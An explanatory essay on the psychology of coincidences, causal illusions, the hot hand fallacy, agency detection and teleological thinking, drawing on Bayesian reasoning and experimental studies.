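In August 1854 cholera broke out in Soho, London, and killed more than 500 people in a fortnight. The physician John Snow, who doubted the common view that bad air spread the disease, suspected a water pump on Broad Street. He found little sign of contamination, but the deaths clustered tightly around the pump. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare this with the flying bombs. In both cases people noticed a cluster on the map of London and inferred a cause, but only Snow's inference was correct.

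Griffiths and Tenenbaum define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to what we currently believe, but not necessarily strongly enough to make us accept it. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, one of New York's lotteries drew the numbers 9-1-1. The probability of that was one in 1,000, the same as for 7-2-3, which nobody would have noticed. Improbability alone therefore doesn't make a draw a coincidence. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that 9-1-1 stands out because some other explanation would make it much more probable, even if that explanation is far-fetched.

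Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The odds before the evidence, or prior odds, depend on how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with. (The base rate in the signal detection example did the same job.)

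Suppose a friend tosses a coin ten times and gets ten heads. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 attempts and a two-headed coin does it every time, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1. If about one coin in 1,000 in the friend's possession has two heads, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the new odds are 1,024 to 999, which is about even. The friend, however, says that she did it by the power of thought. If her power always works, it predicts ten heads just as well as the two-headed coin does. But suppose that the prior probability of such a power is one in a million. Compared with a fair coin, the possible causes now look like this:

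| Cause | Before | After 10 heads | After 20 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-headed coin | 1 in 1,000 | about even | about 1,000 to 1 in favour |
| Power of thought | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 | about even |

Twenty heads shouldn't make anyone half believe in the power of thought. The table compares each cause only with a fair coin, but a two-headed coin would give the same results as the power of thought and started out 1,000 times as likely. It therefore stays 1,000 times as likely however often the friend tosses. To tell the two causes apart, she would need a test that would come out differently for each, such as showing the other side of the coin.

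Now suppose that someone puts the probability of such powers at one in 100 and doesn't think of a trick coin. After ten heads he should be 91% sure that his friend can move coins with her mind. He has weighed the evidence correctly, using the same rule as the sceptic, but his prior was wrong and his list of possible causes was incomplete.

A wrong prior can also make people dismiss a real cause. Someone certain that bad air caused cholera would have called the deaths around the pump a coincidence. A good prior, however, can support a conclusion from little evidence. Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart, and concluded that they were one comet. Three observations are too few for any statistical test, but Newton's physics had made it plausible that a comet might travel in an ellipse and return, as this one did in December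 1758. The psychiatrist Carl Jung, by contrast, inferred a new force that connected events without causing them, which he called synchronicity, from incidents such as a scarab beetle appearing while a patient described a dream about one. He had no established theory to make the force plausible, and it is hard to think of a test that the idea could have failed.

In *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, Griffiths (2004) tested how people judge whether a result is a coincidence. He told some Stanford students that people with supposed psychic powers had tried to influence 100 coin tosses. He told others that scientists had given rats drugs meant to affect the sex of their young. Both groups saw the same numbers, from 47 to 99 heads or males out of 100, and had to say how likely it was that the power or drug worked, or whether the result was just a coincidence. Students found 87 heads as convincing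 as 63 male rats, and 99 heads as convincing as 70 male rats.

Griffiths estimated from the students' answers that a typical student started with a prior of about 23% for a drug and about one in 2,500 for psychic powers. In his model, 70 heads or males out of 100 favours some influence over chance by about 430 to 1. That raises the probability that the drug works from 23% to 99%, but that of psychic powers to only about 15%. Because he chose the priors to fit the answers, the good fit is weak evidence for the model by itself. The more telling result is that students treated the same number of heads or males as evidence in one story and as coincidence in the other.

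Griffiths also showed 235 students maps of where bombs fell and asked how big a coincidence each one was. Their ranking of the maps almost matched the ranking by likelihood ratio. He concluded that people judge well how strongly a coincidence supports an idea, but go wrong because they find the idea too plausible to begin with. He suggests that this may be a remnant of childhood, when many events do have causes that the child hasn't discovered yet. "Small children are justified in being conspiracy theorists", he writes, because adults run their world and communicate in ways children don't understand.

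In ordinary life, unlike in these experiments, people rarely see all of the data. Griffiths's students saw every toss and every bomb, but a person who thinks of an old friend just before she rings doesn't keep a list of the times he thought of her and she didn't ring. People are also poor at counting the opportunities for a coincidence. A group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs, but most people guess that it takes a much larger group. So some false beliefs probably come from wrong priors and others from evidence that was weaker than it looked.

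### The hot hand

For decades the standard example of a false pattern was the hot hand in basketball. Players, coaches and fans believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with professional games and with an experiment in which 26 Cornell University players took up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which they would make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the psychologists concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Falk and Konold cited it as a real-life case of the error participants made in their experiments.

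People in basketball were not persuaded by the study of the hot hand. *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* (2017) quotes the response of Red Auerbach, president of the Boston Celtics: "So, he makes a study. I couldn't care less." Academics took the study seriously, and in 2011 Kahneman was still calling belief in the hot hand a "massive and widespread cognitive illusion".

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the calculation. It seems obvious that a player who always has a 50% chance will make, on average, 50% of the shots that follow a streak of hits. That is false for any limited number of shots, and three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show why. Write down the result of every toss that comes straight after a head, and work out the proportion of heads among them:

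| Tosses | Results after a head | Proportion of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them give a proportion. The average of the six is 2½ divided by 6, or 5/12, which is less than half. The coin is fair, and four of the eight results in the middle column are heads, as expected. But HHH contributes two of those heads and counts as only one sequence, so averaging over sequences gives too little weight to the ones where heads bunch together.

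Gilovich and his colleagues averaged over players, and each player's shots are like one sequence of tosses. The bias is smaller with 100 shots than with three tosses, but it grows with the length of the streak. A player who always has a 50% chance of scoring and takes 100 shots should seem to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players did 3 percentage points better after hits on average. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, that advantage rose to 13 percentage points, which is about the gap between the median three-point shooter in the NBA and the best one. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players did better after hits.

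They also ran a test that avoids the bias, by shuffling each player's hits and misses and checking how often a shuffled order looks as streaky as the real one. It gave the same result. A repeat of the experiment with Olympic players had found a difference of 2 percentage points against the hot hand. Each player took only 40 shots, which made the bias large, and correcting for it turned this into about 18 points in favour. In the NBA's three-point contest, where nobody defends, 33 players averaged a hot-hand advantage of 8 points.

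Other analyses found less evidence for the hot hand. *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* applied a shuffling test to a season of Golden State Warriors games and found that the team's stars rarely showed signs of one. Hot hands are hard to detect in games, though, because defenders crowd a player who seems hot. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) reanalysed the Cornell shots and found evidence against chance for only one player, but it also concluded that 100 shots per player are too few to tell a consistent shooter from a mildly streaky one. So some players probably do get hot, but nobody knows how many or by how much.

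The hot hand case shows that calling a pattern an illusion can itself be an error. Psychologists trying to expose other people's false positives made a false negative that stood for more than thirty years. Miller and Sanjurjo report that nearly every researcher and student they asked shared the mistaken intuition behind this error. But the case doesn't show that fans judge streaks well. People see streaks in coin tosses too, so a fan would probably believe in the hot hand whether or not it existed, and Miller and Sanjurjo think it likely that players and coaches sometimes see one that isn't there.

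They also think the same bias could help explain the gambler's fallacy. If someone watches many short runs of coin tosses and remembers the proportion of heads that followed heads in each run, but not the number of tosses it was based on, those proportions will average less than half.

### Cures that cure nobody

A streak involves only one kind of event. Most superstitions connect two, such as a remedy and a recovery, and the simplest measure of such a connection is

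ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause)

This is how much more often the outcome happens when the supposed cause is present than when it is absent. Suppose that 100 people have a cold and 80 of them take a herbal remedy:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Proportion recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took the remedy | 64 | 16 | 64/80 = 80% |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 | 16/20 = 80% |

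ΔP, the recovery rate with the remedy minus the rate without it, is 80% − 80% = 0, so the remedy made no difference. But 64 people took it and got better, while only 16 got better without it. Believing in the remedy because of these cases is a causal illusion, a belief that one event causes another when the two are statistically independent.

The psychologists Helena Matute, Fernando Blanco and their colleagues have studied when causal illusions are strongest. In a typical experiment, people look at the records of fictitious patients one at a time and then rate how well a drug works. If ΔP is zero, the right answer is always that it doesn't work. Yet people rate the drug higher when most patients recover, and higher when most patients take it, and the illusion is strongest when both are common. These are the conditions in which the cause and the outcome coincide most often. With 100 patients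 and a drug that does nothing, the number who take it and recover varies like this:

| Patients who take the drug | Patients who recover | Take it and recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 80 | 64 |
| 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 20 | 80 | 16 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 |

The top row describes many popular remedies. Most colds and headaches go away, and a person who trusts a remedy takes it every time, so he never finds out what would have happened without it. Someone who always carries a charm has the same problem, unlike the fisherman who put his away after two bad days and so couldn't discover that it worked.

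Timing can make a coincidence look even more like a cause. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* gives the example of rainmaking, where people turn to more and more extreme rituals as a drought goes on, so the last ritual before it rains is likely to be the most extreme. Similarly, people often take medicine when they feel worst, which is when they are most likely to start feeling better anyway.

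In 2014 Ion Yarritu, Matute and Miguel Vadillo tested whether such illusions come from wanting the remedy to work. Some participants tried to produce an outcome that was out of their control, while others watched the same events. The illusion depended on how often the supposed cause occurred, and being personally involved made no difference. But people who badly want an outcome will act more often, which produces more coincidences. This counts against a simple version of the shared-drive claim, since the motive seems to work by changing what people see. It fits the shared-capacity claim better, because the same habit of noticing what goes together would have found a real effect if there had been one. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* notes that people can judge real causes fairly accurately, although the strength of their illusions depends on how researchers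 present the cases.

Peter Lovibond and colleagues question whether these are illusions. ΔP measures the effect of a drug only if the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike. If doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients, and they recovered as often as the others, the drug probably helped. The instructions in most of the experiments don't explain who got the drug or why, so a participant could reasonably believe that it worked.

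*Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) tested whether people credit a useless drug because they assume the treated patients were sicker. Its 260 participants saw 48 fictitious patients with headaches, half of whom took a drug. In each half, 18 out of 24 recovered. Some participants saw an animated coin toss decide whether each patient got the drug, so they had no reason to assume this. They rated the drug at 55 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective), and the rest rated it at 53. In a second experiment, the researchers explained why random assignment matters and let people continue only if they had understood, but this didn't make their ratings more accurate either.

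The illusion was weaker in people who thought that treated patients had recovered for the same reason as untreated ones. Only about a quarter of participants in the first experiment thought this. Most (58%) thought that the drug and the natural course of the illness both played a part. So Lovibond and colleagues seem to be right that people's assumptions about other causes matter, but wrong if they expected a coin toss to change those assumptions.

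A rating of about 53 may exaggerate the problem. On a scale that starts at zero, people who misjudge a useless drug can only rate it too high, and those who have no idea may choose the middle. Some belief in the drug would also be sensible. With only 24 patients in each group, a ten-percentage-point increase in recoveries could easily go undetected, and Griffiths's students thought a new drug had about a 20% chance of working before they saw any results. But this justifies believing in a small effect at most, and participants on average rated the drug halfway to a perfect cure.

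### Learning to look at the other cases

If people form causal illusions because they neglect the cases without the cause, showing them more of those cases should reduce the illusions. In 2011, Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo had people read reports from fictitious patients who felt better after a bogus treatment. The treatment seemed less effective to people who also read reports from patients who had felt better without it.

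In real life nobody supplies the missing reports, so people have to learn to look for them. Itxaso Barberia, Blanco and colleagues tried to teach this to adolescents in 2013. Their lesson introduced control groups and explained that one has to know how often an outcome happens without the supposed cause before giving that cause credit. Half of the students judged fake medicines before the lesson and half after it, and those who had already had the lesson gave more realistic answers. The study can't show whether students would still remember the lesson a few months later when choosing a cold remedy.

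This lesson probably worked because it taught Barberia's students to make the comparison. Barreiro and colleagues' explanation of random assignment, twelve years later, did not work, probably because it taught people only that the comparison would be fair, which is of little use if they don't make it. In Barreiro and colleagues' first experiment, participants considered the recovery rate among treated patients slightly more important than the rate among untreated ones, and the more weight someone gave to the treated patients, the stronger the illusion.

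Weakening the illusion may also have a downside. According to *Reducing the causal illusion*, people prone to it tend to be less anxious and depressed, and it may protect them from learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because nothing they do seems to matter. The paper also links the illusion to superstition and to the use of treatments that lack good evidence.

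## Why do people see someone behind events?

People attribute events to things, such as a drug or a lucky charm, but often also to someone, such as a god who withholds the rain or a secret committee that starts a war. It takes very little to make people see someone behind what happens. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduates a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The psychologists made the film by photographing cardboard cut-outs, which they moved a short distance between pictures.

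They asked 34 women to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though by the end even she was calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with a second man. The men fight, and she hides in a room, where the first man corners her. The couple escape, and he smashes the room in a rage.

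Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and these viewers agreed closely about the characters. All but one described the large triangle with words like "mean", "quarrelsome" or "bully". Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, though one saw a witch trying to catch two children. When 44 women watched the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one story, Man escapes Fate for a while and fails to understand Woman.

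Researchers have often cited the film as evidence that people see agents (beings that act on intentions) where there are none. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, object that Heider and Simmel deliberately made the shapes move as agents do, and that viewers in later experiments stopped seeing agents when just one of these movements was missing. The viewers also knew that triangles don't have feelings. They correctly assumed that the film-makers meant to portray something, and described what they thought it was.

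A fairer test includes shapes that weren't animated to behave like people. In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) showed people three kinds of short clips and asked whether the shapes were moving intentionally. Viewers said yes to 96% of the clips with intentional movement, 10% of those with mechanical movement and 55% of those with random movement. So people can tell intentional movement from mechanical movement, but they often see a purpose in random movement.

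### A boulder taken for a bear

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that religion grows out of anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human features in things that are not human. As with the rustling grass, it is safer to assume that something is alive. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear gets a fright, but the opposite mistake may be fatal. Guthrie added that nothing matters to people as much as other people, so we look for human patterns first, and see faces in clouds or hear an angry god in the thunder.

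In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett turned this into a proposal about the mind. He suggested that humans have a hyperactive agency detection device, a mechanism specialised for noticing agents and so sensitive that it often goes off when there is nobody about. *Religion and Morality* distinguishes a narrow version of the idea from a broad one. On the narrow version, people perceive agents in unclear sights and sounds, such as figures in the stars. On the broad version, they also credit agents with patterns and events that have no obvious physical cause. Someone who comes across a crop circle and infers a maker has not perceived anyone. (Crop circles do have makers, of course, and the mistake lies in thinking that they come from space.)

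Barrett thought that a rustle only occasionally leads people to imagine a ghost, because they usually drop the idea of an agent when they find nothing. When they do build on the idea, they use theory of mind, the ordinary ability to work out what others think and want, to give the agent beliefs and wishes.

Michael Shermer made a similar addition to his account of patternicity in a 2009 column, *Why People Believe Invisible Agents Control the World*. He coined "agenticity" for the tendency to believe that invisible beings with intentions control the world. His examples include belief in ghosts, aliens, an Intelligent Designer and the Illuminati, as well as the belief that a government can rescue an economy. The last example stretches the term too far, because governments exist and have intentions, and whether they can rescue an economy is an economic question.

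The idea that wariness of bears led to belief in gods has two steps, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that people detect agents that aren't there, and the second is that these false detections cause belief in gods, spirits or plots. A person could jump at every noise without believing in ghosts, or believe in ghosts because her grandmother did.

### How jumpy are people?

Psychologists often test agent detection with "point-light walkers". On a dark screen, a dozen white dots mark the joints of a walking person, and viewers recognise the walker easily. On half of the trials the experimenter scatters these dots so that they no longer form a person, and on every trial adds other moving dots to make the task harder. The viewer says whether a walker is present, and the answers give a sensitivity and a criterion, as in the search for words among random letters.

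Maij and colleagues used this task in four of their six experiments, which had 233 participants altogether. They reasoned that a device that evolved to protect people from danger should be most prone to false detections when people are afraid. So they showed some participants pictures of snakes and guns, played horror music to others, and in the last experiment sent 31 people through a dark basement in virtual reality while they listened for voices in white noise. None of this increased false detections. In every experiment with walkers or voices, participants leaned towards saying that nobody was there. They leaned slightly the other way only with the moving shapes, which fits a suggestion by Anders Lisdorf, a scholar of religion, that people are too quick to infer intentions but not to perceive agents.

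The fear was mild, though. Participants found the snakes and guns no more frightening than pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches. The basement raised anxiety the most, but only from 1.8 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. Missing a walker also didn't affect participants' safety, so someone weighing the consequences had no reason to lean towards saying yes. The results are therefore evidence against a reflex triggered by any unclear sign, but much weaker evidence against caution that depends on what is at stake.

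Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, tested whether fear is linked to sensing agents. They put people in a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and asked them to press a button whenever they felt they had detected one of the "beings" said to live there. They told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral. The forest contained no beings, but 65% of the 199 people in the final sample pressed the button at least once.

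The group that expected hostile beings pressed it 4.9 times on average, and the other group 3.1 times. But people varied greatly (one person pressed it 61 times), and chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% standard. The researchers also tested whether the effect was too small to matter, and could not show that either. People who felt more anxious reported more beings, but they rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so thinking they were not alone may have made them anxious.

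Sounds prompted most of the reports, and only three involved seeing a being. Some participants realised that they had reacted to their own virtual footsteps. This is relevant because *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* describes a rival account of felt presences, in which the brain misreads conflicting signals from a person's own body. If that account is right, some experiences of ghosts come from people losing track of their own bodies, not from a mechanism for detecting predators.

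Even where false detections are common, they may not last long enough to give rise to a religion. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite evidence that when people see a face in an inanimate object, the brain corrects the mistake within about a quarter of a second, and nobody concludes that the object is alive.

### Do believers see more people who aren't there?

If false detections cause belief, people who make more of them should believe more. For *Paranormal believers are more prone to illusory agency detection than skeptics* (2013), the psychologist Michiel van Elk gave the walker task to sceptics and believers in the paranormal. The believers were worse at telling walkers from scattered dots and more often reported a walker when there was none. Maij and colleagues put the effect at 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. It disappeared when there were very many distracting dots.

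Van Elk found that the false detections were associated with belief in telepathy, precognition, spiritualism and superstition, but found no relation with traditional religious belief. This is awkward for Guthrie and Barrett, whose main aim was to explain belief in gods.

*Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* raises a further doubt. In this later experiment, held at a paranormal fair, people classified unclear pictures as faces or houses. Believers showed no preference for faces, while sceptics were biased towards houses, often mistaking faces for them. In the walker task, people reported an agent by saying yes, so believers' answers may reflect a greater readiness to say yes to any question (a low criterion) rather than a specifically social bias.

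Most other tests have found no link. Maij and colleagues combined four of their experiments, with 130 people, and found that neither religious nor paranormal belief predicted a readiness to detect agents. Szymanek and colleagues found no correlation between button presses in the forest and any of their questions about religion, spirituality or supernatural beings. Dolan (2020), writing for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes another virtual reality study in which people with stronger beliefs in supernatural agents made no more false detections, although certain superstitions may have been associated with them. But a link with belief would be hard to detect in the first two samples, because they included few believers. Maij and colleagues' participants were mostly students in Amsterdam, with average religiosity between 1.4 and 2.6 on a seven-point scale in the experiments that are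 easiest to compare, and the forest walkers were mostly unreligious Czechs and Slovaks.

The evidence about conspiracy theories is more favourable. In *Someone is pulling the strings* (2016), a study of 202 people, Douglas, Sutton and colleagues found that those who tended to attribute intentions to inanimate objects were more likely to agree with a range of conspiracy theories. As the researchers had expected, this tendency also accounted for the link between lower education and greater belief in conspiracies.

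This evidence differs from a button press in the fog, because a person who says that the wind has intentions is making a judgement and hasn't perceived anybody. Conspiracy theories also need no new kind of being, since the suspects are usually real people, and people do sometimes conspire. The believer overestimates how much of what happens is intended. A correlation also can't show that the habit of seeing intentions comes before the belief in conspiracies. Hart and Graether (2018) suggest a possible motive for the habit in *Something's Going on Here*. People may prefer having someone to blame to living in a cruel and unjust universe.

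### Teaching first, ghosts second

The psychologist Marc Andersen proposed in 2019 that belief in spirits leads people to sense them, rather than the other way round. His account does not require a special mental device for detecting agents. It belongs to a family of theories known as predictive coding, in which the brain constantly guesses what is out there and checks the guess against the senses. Bayes' rule explains how this can lead people to see ghosts. In thick fog, a person and a tree are about equally likely to appear as a dark shape, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and seeing the shape barely changes the odds that it is a person. Someone who enters the wood convinced that spirits live there will leave still convinced, and may well think they met one.

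Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019), in *Agency detection in predictive minds*, tested this in another virtual forest with nobody in it. People who thought they were likely to meet a being falsely detected one far more often than people who thought it unlikely. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but much less than expectation did.

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, did the same with point-light walkers, which allowed them to measure misses as well. They told some of their 74 participants that 75% of the displays would contain a walker, and the others that 25% would. The true figure was 50% for everyone. It is possible to work out what a perfectly rational observer would do with this information. To make as few errors as possible, she should set her criterion at

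c = −ln(odds of a walker before looking) / d′

With a 75% chance of a walker the odds are 3 to 1, and with a 25% chance they are 1 to 3. The best criterion then depends on how clearly she can see:

| Sensitivity (d′) | Best c if she expects 75% | Best c if she expects 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| 1 | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | +2.20 |

An expectation should count for more when the view is worse, and the participants behaved roughly this way. Those who expected many walkers said yes more readily, and the gap between the groups was widest when the noise was heaviest. That gap was about half a unit of c, which is smaller than the rule recommends. People who expected few walkers also missed more of the real ones.

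The participants may not have seen any extra walkers. When the dots were hard to make out, they could have relied on the percentage the experimenters had given them. That would be a sensible way to answer, but it wouldn't mean they perceived someone who wasn't there. But they don't seem to have been trying to please the experimenters, because the effect vanished among the 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study early on.

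Both groups also became more likely to say no as the noise increased, whatever they expected. An oversensitive detection device should make people more likely to say yes as noise increases. Belief in the supernatural had no direct association with readiness to say yes in this study either.

Expectations may also shape what kind of being people think they have met. In the foggy forest, one participant who had heard that the beings were hostile compared them to Slenderman, a faceless monster from internet horror stories, while people in the neutral group imagined forest fairies and shy, harmless creatures. Andersen and colleagues suggest that religious teaching works similarly. Believers learn where to expect a spirit, go there and sense one, and the experience confirms what they were taught. Prior belief could also be why Van Elk's paranormal believers saw more walkers. This would explain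 how belief in spirits persists, but not how it began, since the first believers had no one to teach them.

### Minds as explanations

Willard and Russell-Wilks argue that the search for an over-sensitive detector has failed, producing no supporting evidence in nearly 30 years. This slightly understates van Elk's 2013 result, but their other objection doesn't depend on the experiments. Many gods have no body that anyone could mistake for something else. Worshippers also care about what a god thinks and wants, whereas a frightened person who detects a bear should run away without considering its thoughts.

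One proposal is that people invent supernatural agents to explain things. When something important happens and no simpler cause is available, people fall back on the explanation they know best, that someone wanted it to happen. They then see a storm, for example, as a sign of anger. This gives them something to do about storms, because they can try to placate an angry being. Working out what the being wants takes effort and practice, and each generation can add to the answer.

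One example comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard pointed out that termites had eaten the supports, which the Azande already knew. To them, termites explained why the granary fell, but not why it fell at that moment on those particular people.

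This theory again suggests that science and superstition share a drive. Willard and Russell-Wilks write that curiosity leads people to both technology and gods. If they are right, the same wish for explanation lies behind a theory of termites and a theory of witches. But they also expect scientific and religious explanations to compete. They argue that religious explanations of weather and disease have declined as scientific ones became available, and that rainmaking rituals in China declined because people changed their minds about what causes rain, not because anyone showed that the rituals didn't work. If one kind of explanation can satisfy the wish and remove the need for the other, a stronger wish need not lead to more of both.

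The evidence for their own view is still indirect. People who attribute more human qualities to nature and objects are also more likely to believe in supernatural beings, but the beliefs could be causing the attributions. And the psychologists who measured these attributions mostly used questionnaires, which don't show whether anyone was trying to explain anything.

### What are rocks pointy for?

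A purpose can suggest an agent even when nobody has seen or heard one. If rain exists so that crops can grow, it is natural to ask who arranged it. Philosophers call an explanation by purpose "teleological". Such an explanation suits a teapot's spout, because its maker intended it for pouring. Hearts are for pumping blood in a looser sense, since natural selection kept the ones that pumped well. Rocks and clouds have neither a maker nor a history of selection, so they aren't for anything.

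Children are less strict than adults about where they see purpose. In a study published in 1999, the psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked American schoolchildren and adults why some rocks were pointy. They could choose a physical explanation (bits of stuff had piled up over a long time) or a purpose (for example, the points stopped animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them). Children were much more likely than adults to choose the purpose. In a second experiment, Kelemen first explained to children in purely physical terms how such things form. The younger children still preferred purposes, and only the fourth graders (aged nine or ten) shifted at all.

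Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested whether people grow out of seeing purposes in nature by studying physical scientists, who might be expected to have done so completely. For *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), they recruited scientists from leading American universities and had them judge one-sentence explanations as true or false. Some of the explanations gave natural things an unwarranted purpose, such as "The sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life," which is quoted in *Do leaves exist to provide shade?* (2012), an interview with Kelemen. Some scientists had about three seconds for each sentence, and others had no time limit. Undergraduates and members of the public of the same age as the scientists did the same task.

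In all three groups, hurried people accepted more of the false purposes than unhurried people did. The hurried scientists still did well on the control sentences, so they weren't just agreeing with everything or failing to read. Overall, the scientists accepted fewer false purposes than either the students or the public.

In a second study, the researchers compared the scientists with humanities scholars, who also accepted more purpose-based explanations when hurried. The two groups accepted about the same number. The British Psychological Society quotes the researchers' conclusion that scientific training and knowledge do "no more to ameliorate" these ideas than a long education in the humanities.

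Kelemen and her colleagues think that people explain things in terms of purpose by default, and that education teaches them to override this default without getting rid of it. Under time pressure they can't override it, so they fall back on it. If this is right, a physicist and a child share the same default, which would support the shared-capacity claim. Their view would also fit the filter claim, because the scientists needed only a few more seconds to reject many of the explanations they accepted in a hurry.

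The result could have another explanation. Warmth does nurture life, and the sun does radiate heat, so a hurried reader with no tendency to see purposes in nature may confirm both facts and run out of time before considering the "because". The control sentences can rule this out only if some of them also joined two true facts with a false "because".

The comparison between groups also can't show what training did, because nobody tested the scientists before their training. People who become professors may already have judged such sentences more carefully than their classmates at eighteen. If education did make the difference, the scientists' lower overall acceptance suggests that it may have weakened the habit as well as teaching them to override it. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people at the beginning and end of their training, both hurried and unhurried. If training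 only teaches people to override the habit, their unhurried answers should improve while their hurried ones stay much the same.

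## What do explanations and stories add to a pattern, and when do they mislead?

Someone can know that a red sky at night usually means good weather the next day without knowing why. Wilson and Keil use this example in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* to distinguish prediction from explanation. Explanations are useful because they carry over to cases that nobody has observed yet. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but a mechanic who can explain why it starts can also predict what will happen if a cable comes loose or the night is very cold, and can probably mend a lawnmower too.

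For the same reason, a wrong explanation can do more harm than a wrong pattern. A man who thinks a herbal remedy cures his colds has one false belief. If he decides it works by clearing toxins from the blood, he will also expect it to cure hangovers and tiredness, and when it fails he can say he had too many toxins.

### The theory drive

People also seem to want explanations for their own sake. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed a reason for this in 1998 and developed it in a chapter of Keil and Wilson's *Explanation and Cognition* (2000). She argues that humans evolved a system for forming theories because it helps children learn how causes work in whatever world they grow up in. She compares these theories to maps. A rat that has learned only to turn left and then right will get lost if it starts from a different place in the maze, but a rat with a mental map can still find the food.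 A child with a "causal map" can likewise use a tool in a way she has never tried.

In an experiment by Gopnik and David Sobel, three-year-olds watched a machine that lit up and played music when the experimenter put certain objects on it. The experimenter told them that one of these objects was a "blicket" and asked for the other blicket. The children chose the other object that had set off the machine, even if it looked quite different. When the experimenter only held objects over the machine and pressed a button to light it up, the children didn't group those objects together.

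Children have to experiment to build such maps, which takes a lot of energy and annoys their parents. Gopnik suggests that evolution therefore made experimenting rewarding. People feel a "hmm" when they meet something their theories don't cover, and an "aha" when they find an explanation. On her account, the pleasure of the "aha" exists because it leads people to form theories, just as the pleasure of orgasm exists because it leads to babies, though people may feel that the pleasure is the goal in both cases. She also thinks that two-year-olds who insist on doing what their parents have forbidden are running experiments on how people's desires differ.

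The comparison with sex suggests that the feeling of understanding doesn't always serve its function. Many satisfying explanations are false, just as most sex doesn't lead to a baby. Gopnik thinks that magical and religious explanations are often like visual illusions, in which the system works normally but gets the wrong answer. People who blame a drought on an angry god have a theory and feel that they understand the drought. In more extreme cases, people have the feeling without any theory. Mystics sometimes feel that everything suddenly makes sense but can't say how, and people wake at night with solutions that seem brilliant but look like nonsense in the morning. Gopnik also mentions paranoia, and Conrad's apophany, in which a hidden meaning appears and the dread lifts, would fit well.

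Gopnik thinks that one system and one drive lie behind both science and magic, and that science adds a filter, which she calls "cognitive optometry" because it corrects the system's flaws as glasses correct eyesight. Her evidence for the drive is thin, though. She relies on introspection, everyday observations of children, and her impression that children in her experiments frowned while between theories and looked delighted once they had a new one. She also assumes that children learn much as scientists do, which *Explanations as orgasms*, a 2006 Cognition and Culture blog post, calls implausible.

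The post also describes experiments by Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley that make the drive look less general. They asked some people to explain a belief and others to list things the belief could explain. Those who explained the belief valued it less afterwards. Religious participants valued their belief in God less after explaining God's existence than after using God to explain other things. People may therefore be reluctant to look for explanations of the beliefs they value most, even if they like explanations in general.

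Liquin and Lombrozo's *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood* (2020) provides better evidence for a drive. It defines this kind of curiosity as an emotional state that motivates a person to learn how or why something is the case, and reviews what triggers and satisfies it. Infants prefer to explore objects that have just violated their expectations, and may be looking for the reason. Preschoolers play longer with a new toy if an adult has looked surprised by it or asked a question about it. Children who ask why are more likely to repeat the question if the reply explains nothing. But children don't pursue everything they can't explain, and they seem to be choosier when they see no future use for the answer.

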